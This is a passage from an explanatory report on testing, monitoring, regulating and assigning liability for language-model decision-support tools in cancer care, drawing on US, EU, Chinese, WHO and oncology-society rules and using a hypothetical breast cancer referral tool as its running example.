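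### What reporting guidelines ask for

Three guidelines list what researchers should report at different stages of evaluation. TRIPOD-LLM covers tests of language models, with 19 main items and 50 subitems (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*). DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use on real patients (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

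| Guideline | Some of what researchers should report |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | The model's version and last training date, the prompts and settings, the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data, who marked the answers and how well they agreed |
| DECIDE-AI | Who the users were and how they were prepared, how often and why they departed from the advice, any changes to the tool during the study, errors and harm |
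| CONSORT-AI | The version, how researchers handled poor or missing data, how the output contributed to decisions, an analysis of the tool's errors or a reason for not doing one |

For the HER2 question, readers need only the model's training date to know whether it could have learned the 2026 guideline. DECIDE-AI treats both clinicians and patients as study participants, because a tool's effect depends on who uses it. It makes a comparison group optional, because a small early study can't show that a tool works.

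A study can follow every item and still be badly designed, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating compliance as a sign of quality. Many studies do not follow every item. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of cancer chatbots. None published its prompts in full, which another hospital would need to repeat the test, and only one mentioned TRIPOD-LLM.

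### After launch

Errors in daily use are too rare for a hospital to notice quickly by checking a sample of cases. Suppose the 40 hospitals together audit 50 of their 200 new patients each month, and an update raises the severe error rate to 2%. More than a third of monthly audits would find no severe errors. The hospitals might need three months of audits to be fairly sure of finding one, and by then about 12 women would have received severely wrong advice.

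Running a bank of test cases can reveal the same problem in an afternoon. The team would keep the cases from the earlier steps and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model, someone edits the prompt, or the guideline changes. When the guideline changes, specialists would first rewrite the affected reference answers and add cases near the new boundaries. If the tool failed these cases, the hospitals would switch it off for the patients covered by the change until it passed. Suppliers do not always announce updates, so the software should also run a few dozen of the cases every night.

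The bank loses its value if developers adjust the tool until it passes, so the team should keep some cases secret and replace others with cases from recent patients. The bank also cannot cover problems nobody has thought of, so the hospitals still need audits, an easy way for clinicians to report errors, and a named person with the authority to turn the tool off. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models, so any schedule for these checks is partly guesswork.

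### Models that change faster than trials finish

The breast cancer trial would recruit for 20 months, and the supplier might replace the model several times before the trial ended. Critics of trials conclude that the results would apply to a tool that was no longer on sale. Handler acknowledges that newer systems have already superseded many of the models in the studies she describes.

One solution is to let the model change during the trial under rules set in advance. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal by Rosenthal and colleagues for developers to update a model under the trial's supervision, with continuous monitoring. Vasey and colleagues report that experts disagree about changing a model during a trial. Changes outside the protocol are questionable in a comparative trial, and some researchers reject all changes because they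 make the results hard to interpret.

Updating the tool during the trial seems the better choice here. The comparison remains fair because both groups of hospitals run at the same time, and the trial tests what hospitals need to know, which is whether a tool that is kept up to date improves care. However, the overall result would not show which version was responsible, and a good average might hide the harm from a version used for three months. The committee should therefore review each version's results separately, although the numbers will be small.

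Much of what a trial measures also changes more slowly than the models. A new version does not shorten the journey to an oncologist or speed up the pathology laboratory. Clinicians' habits may also persist, even though a model's behavior can change abruptly between versions. On the oncology benchmark described earlier, one version of Gemini asked for evidence far less often than the version before it. A physician who trusted the older version because it asked questions could be badly misled by the newer one.

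The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. For a small update, retesting on the case bank is enough. A new model should also run silently beside the old one for a few weeks. If its answers are noticeably more decisive or persuasive, the team should repeat the planted-error test. A new trial is necessary only when the tool takes on a different task or different users.

Supporters are right that waiting for evidence could harm patients. If the tool would get 15% more of the 360 women a year to an oncologist in time, then each year without it, about 54 women would be treated in the wrong order, leading to two to four recurrences or deaths that the right order would have prevented. The trial would reduce this harm because half the hospitals would have the tool while it ran. All 40 hospitals could get the card once it passed its own, much shorter test.

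## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

In the United States, a company could probably sell the breast cancer tool described above without giving the regulator any evidence that it works. In the European Union, the same tool would count as a medical device, and an outside body would have to assess it before sale. Neither the US nor the EU requires hospitals to run a silent trial or test their clinicians with planted errors. Oncology societies recommend validation and human oversight, but they cannot enforce either.

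### The US exemption for decision support

US law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding, so a company may satisfy the law in another way.

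To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals from medical equipment. This rules out a tool that reads microscope slides, though one that reads the pathologist's written report can qualify. The software must work from medical information, such as the patient's record and treatment guidelines, and support the professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. It must also let her review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

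Several of the FDA's examples concern cancer. A program that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer that a pathologist has confirmed does not count as a device. Neither does one that suggests lung cancer drugs after a doctor enters the result of an authorised mutation test. But a program that reads the raw genetic data and recommends drugs is a device.

The breast cancer tool would often give a single recommendation, to call a medical oncologist before booking surgery. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, a single specific recommendation was enough to make software a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's closest example to this tool is software that assigns patients with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon. The FDA could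 reverse this enforcement policy without a new law.

The FDA does not extend this leniency to emergencies, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. Software that warns of sepsis or advises whether to transfer a stroke patient is a device. A tool that told a nurse whether the man with a fever after chemotherapy needed to come in would almost certainly be a device too.

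### Can the physician review the basis?

The FDA recommends that software identify its intended users and patients, list the information it needs, describe in plain language how its developers built and tested it, and point out missing or unexpected data. In the FDA's examples, the intended user has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or assess the studies behind the advice. That user may be a nurse, a pharmacist or any doctor, and the guidance does not require specialist training. A company that sells to family doctors therefore has to explain the advice in terms they can follow.

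The physician with the HER2-positive patient could review the tool's advice to refer if it quoted the guideline threshold, which she could compare with her own records in a few minutes. The tool would also need to give the guideline's date and warn her that nobody has biopsied the enlarged node.

AGO and the FDA differ on trastuzumab deruxtecan, and a physician choosing between their positions would have to read the trials and judge how closely the trial patients resembled her own. One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of studies. The program is exempt from regulation as a device if it provides the full study reports and a summary of each study's strength, and if its users have the training to assess them. An oncologist has that training, but a physician at a regional hospital probably does not. On this reading, software that is exempt when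 its maker intends it for oncologists could be a device when intended for regional hospital physicians.

Reviewing the basis of advice also does little to reveal what the advice left out. The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead people to omit steps the software did not prompt, but the agency's recommendations deal mainly with missing data, not with missing advice such as a referral the software failed to suggest.

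Language models also make it hard for physicians to check the basis for their advice. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and counts as a device because its maker does not disclose enough for doctors to tell which information from the record it considered, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or what most influenced its recommendation. Companies rarely disclose their language models' training data in much detail, and a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it produced that answer. Quoting the guideline and showing how the patient fits it would help, because the physician could then judge the advice without trusting the model.

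The condition also concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a tool could satisfy it even if most doctors never opened the sources. The FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". The planted-error experiments showed that doctors can miss mistakes in advice even when they are able to check it.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none used generative AI, which includes language models, according to MedTech Dive. A lawyer told the magazine that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work or following up on established guidelines. General-purpose chatbots are also outside the FDA's oversight, so device rules do not protect patients when a physician consults one about their care.

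In August the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change its policy. Under the paper's approach, a tool's risk would depend on how strongly the tool directs the user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the discussion paper does not settle which functions count as devices. The firm expects that formal policy could take months or years.

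One idea in the paper is to evaluate these devices somewhat as medical boards evaluate doctors. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA drew on proposals for licensing exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. This approach would be closer to the staged testing described earlier than current US rules are. However, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

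The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would work better for a tool whose mistakes show up within days than for the breast cancer tool, whose mistakes could take years to cause a recurrence.

### Two laws in the European Union

EU device law covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients, with no exemption for advice that a professional can review. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. The breast cancer tool would probably be class IIb or III.

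The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the political agreement of May 2026 settled a long argument over whether these devices came under both the AI Act and device law. Developers will have to meet the requirements of both, including the AI Act's rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

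Hospitals will also have to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify how much oncology such a person needs to know, so a hospital without an oncologist would face much the same problem as under the US exemption.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027 (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*). An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*). Systems for triaging emergency patients may have to comply earlier, from 2 December 2027, because the Act lists that use separately. Device law continues to regulate these tools during the delay.

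The rules could still change before 2028. The July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed revising device law in a way that might free most AI devices from the high-risk duties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The July amendment did not include such a broad exemption.

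The table applies the US and EU rules to the breast cancer tool.

| Safeguard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before sale | Not required if the tool qualifies for the exemption or the FDA chooses not to enforce | Compulsory |
| A professional who can judge the advice | A condition of the exemption | Competent oversight compulsory from 2 August 2028 |
| AI training for hospital staff | No general federal duty | Hospitals must support staff's understanding of AI |
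| Monitoring by the maker after sale | Compulsory only under device rules | Compulsory |
| Silent trial in the hospital | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### China and the World Health Organization

China's device regulator issued rules for classifying medical AI in 2021. Under these rules, software that mainly analyses data from medical devices, such as scans, counts as a medical device. It belongs in the highest risk class if it helps doctors make decisions and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. Software that works from patients' complaints or the written conclusions of test reports does not count as a device. A language model that reads only such text may therefore not need registration as a device, even if its advice affects cancer treatment.

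The health ministry's 2022 rules for online care prohibit AI from replacing the doctor in a consultation and from generating prescriptions automatically. They do not stop a village doctor from relying heavily on a model's advice. The government plans to bring AI help to practically all primary-level institutions by 2030, but a clinic could meet that target without showing that its patients receive better care.

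The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance advises governments, developers and health services on large multimodal models, which process text along with images or other data. It warns that clinicians may overlook a model's errors or wrongly delegate difficult choices to it. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve models for health care, and require independent audits after large-scale release. Many of the countries with the fewest oncologists also have small regulators, so they may have to rely on assessments from countries with different patients and drugs.

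### What the oncology societies advise

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has the most detailed advice. A panel of 20 experts produced the *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025), which separates tools for patients, tools for health professionals and tools that run in the background of hospital record systems. For tools that professionals use, ESMO (2025) calls for formal validation, transparency about limitations and "explicit human accountability for clinical decisions". It also warns that gaps in the patient's record can lead to misleading answers. The guidance covers only models that assist people, and ESMO expects to write separate guidance for models that can act on their own.

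None of the guidance's three categories is for clinicians outside oncology. Its advice to health professionals on validation and accountability covers family doctors in principle. But Miriam Koopman, who co-wrote the guidance, described the category for health professionals as tools for oncology professionals in the ESMO Daily Reporter article *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*.

In 2024, the American Society of Clinical Oncology published six broad principles for AI, including transparency, accountability and keeping human interaction in care. It asks developers to take responsibility for their models, but it does not set separate standards for non-specialists either. Neither society's advice is law, although a court could use it as evidence of what careful practice involves.

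### Who answers for an error

Few courts have decided who is responsible when a clinician follows a language model's bad advice, so lawyers mostly have to apply older rules. In a negligence case, a court usually compares the clinician with a reasonably competent clinician in her position. If the tool recommends surgery first and the clinician agrees, she cannot defend herself simply by saying that the tool recommended it. The patient's lawyer would argue that a competent generalist would have called an oncologist.

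If the tool recommends calling an oncologist and the clinician books surgery anyway, she is not automatically negligent. The patient may have refused drugs, for instance. But the recommendation would probably remain in the software's records, and her decision would be hard to defend without a documented reason for ignoring it. Her hospital may also be liable, either as her employer or for choosing a poor tool and failing to maintain it.

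The developer's liability is harder to predict. US courts have not settled when software counts as a product under strict liability rules for defective goods. A developer can also argue that the doctor was responsible for checking the advice. The US exemption may strengthen that argument, because a company qualifies for it by letting doctors review the software's advice.

Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The FDA could demand more evidence from developers, but it does not decide malpractice claims, which mostly fall under state law.

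The EU is making it easier to bring claims against developers. A new product liability directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused her harm, but does not have to prove that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts have yet to decide whether an occasional wrong answer makes a language model defective. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

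Even a patient who received clearly wrong advice may struggle to prove that it harmed her. Suppose 20 of every 100 women who have surgery first have a recurrence or die within seven years. By the earlier estimate, the right order of treatment would have prevented four to eight of these events. The chance that the wrong order caused any one of these events is then 20 to 40%, but many courts require more than 50%. Some US states allow claims for a lost chance of a better outcome, but elsewhere a patient could lose even if everyone agreed that the advice was wrong.
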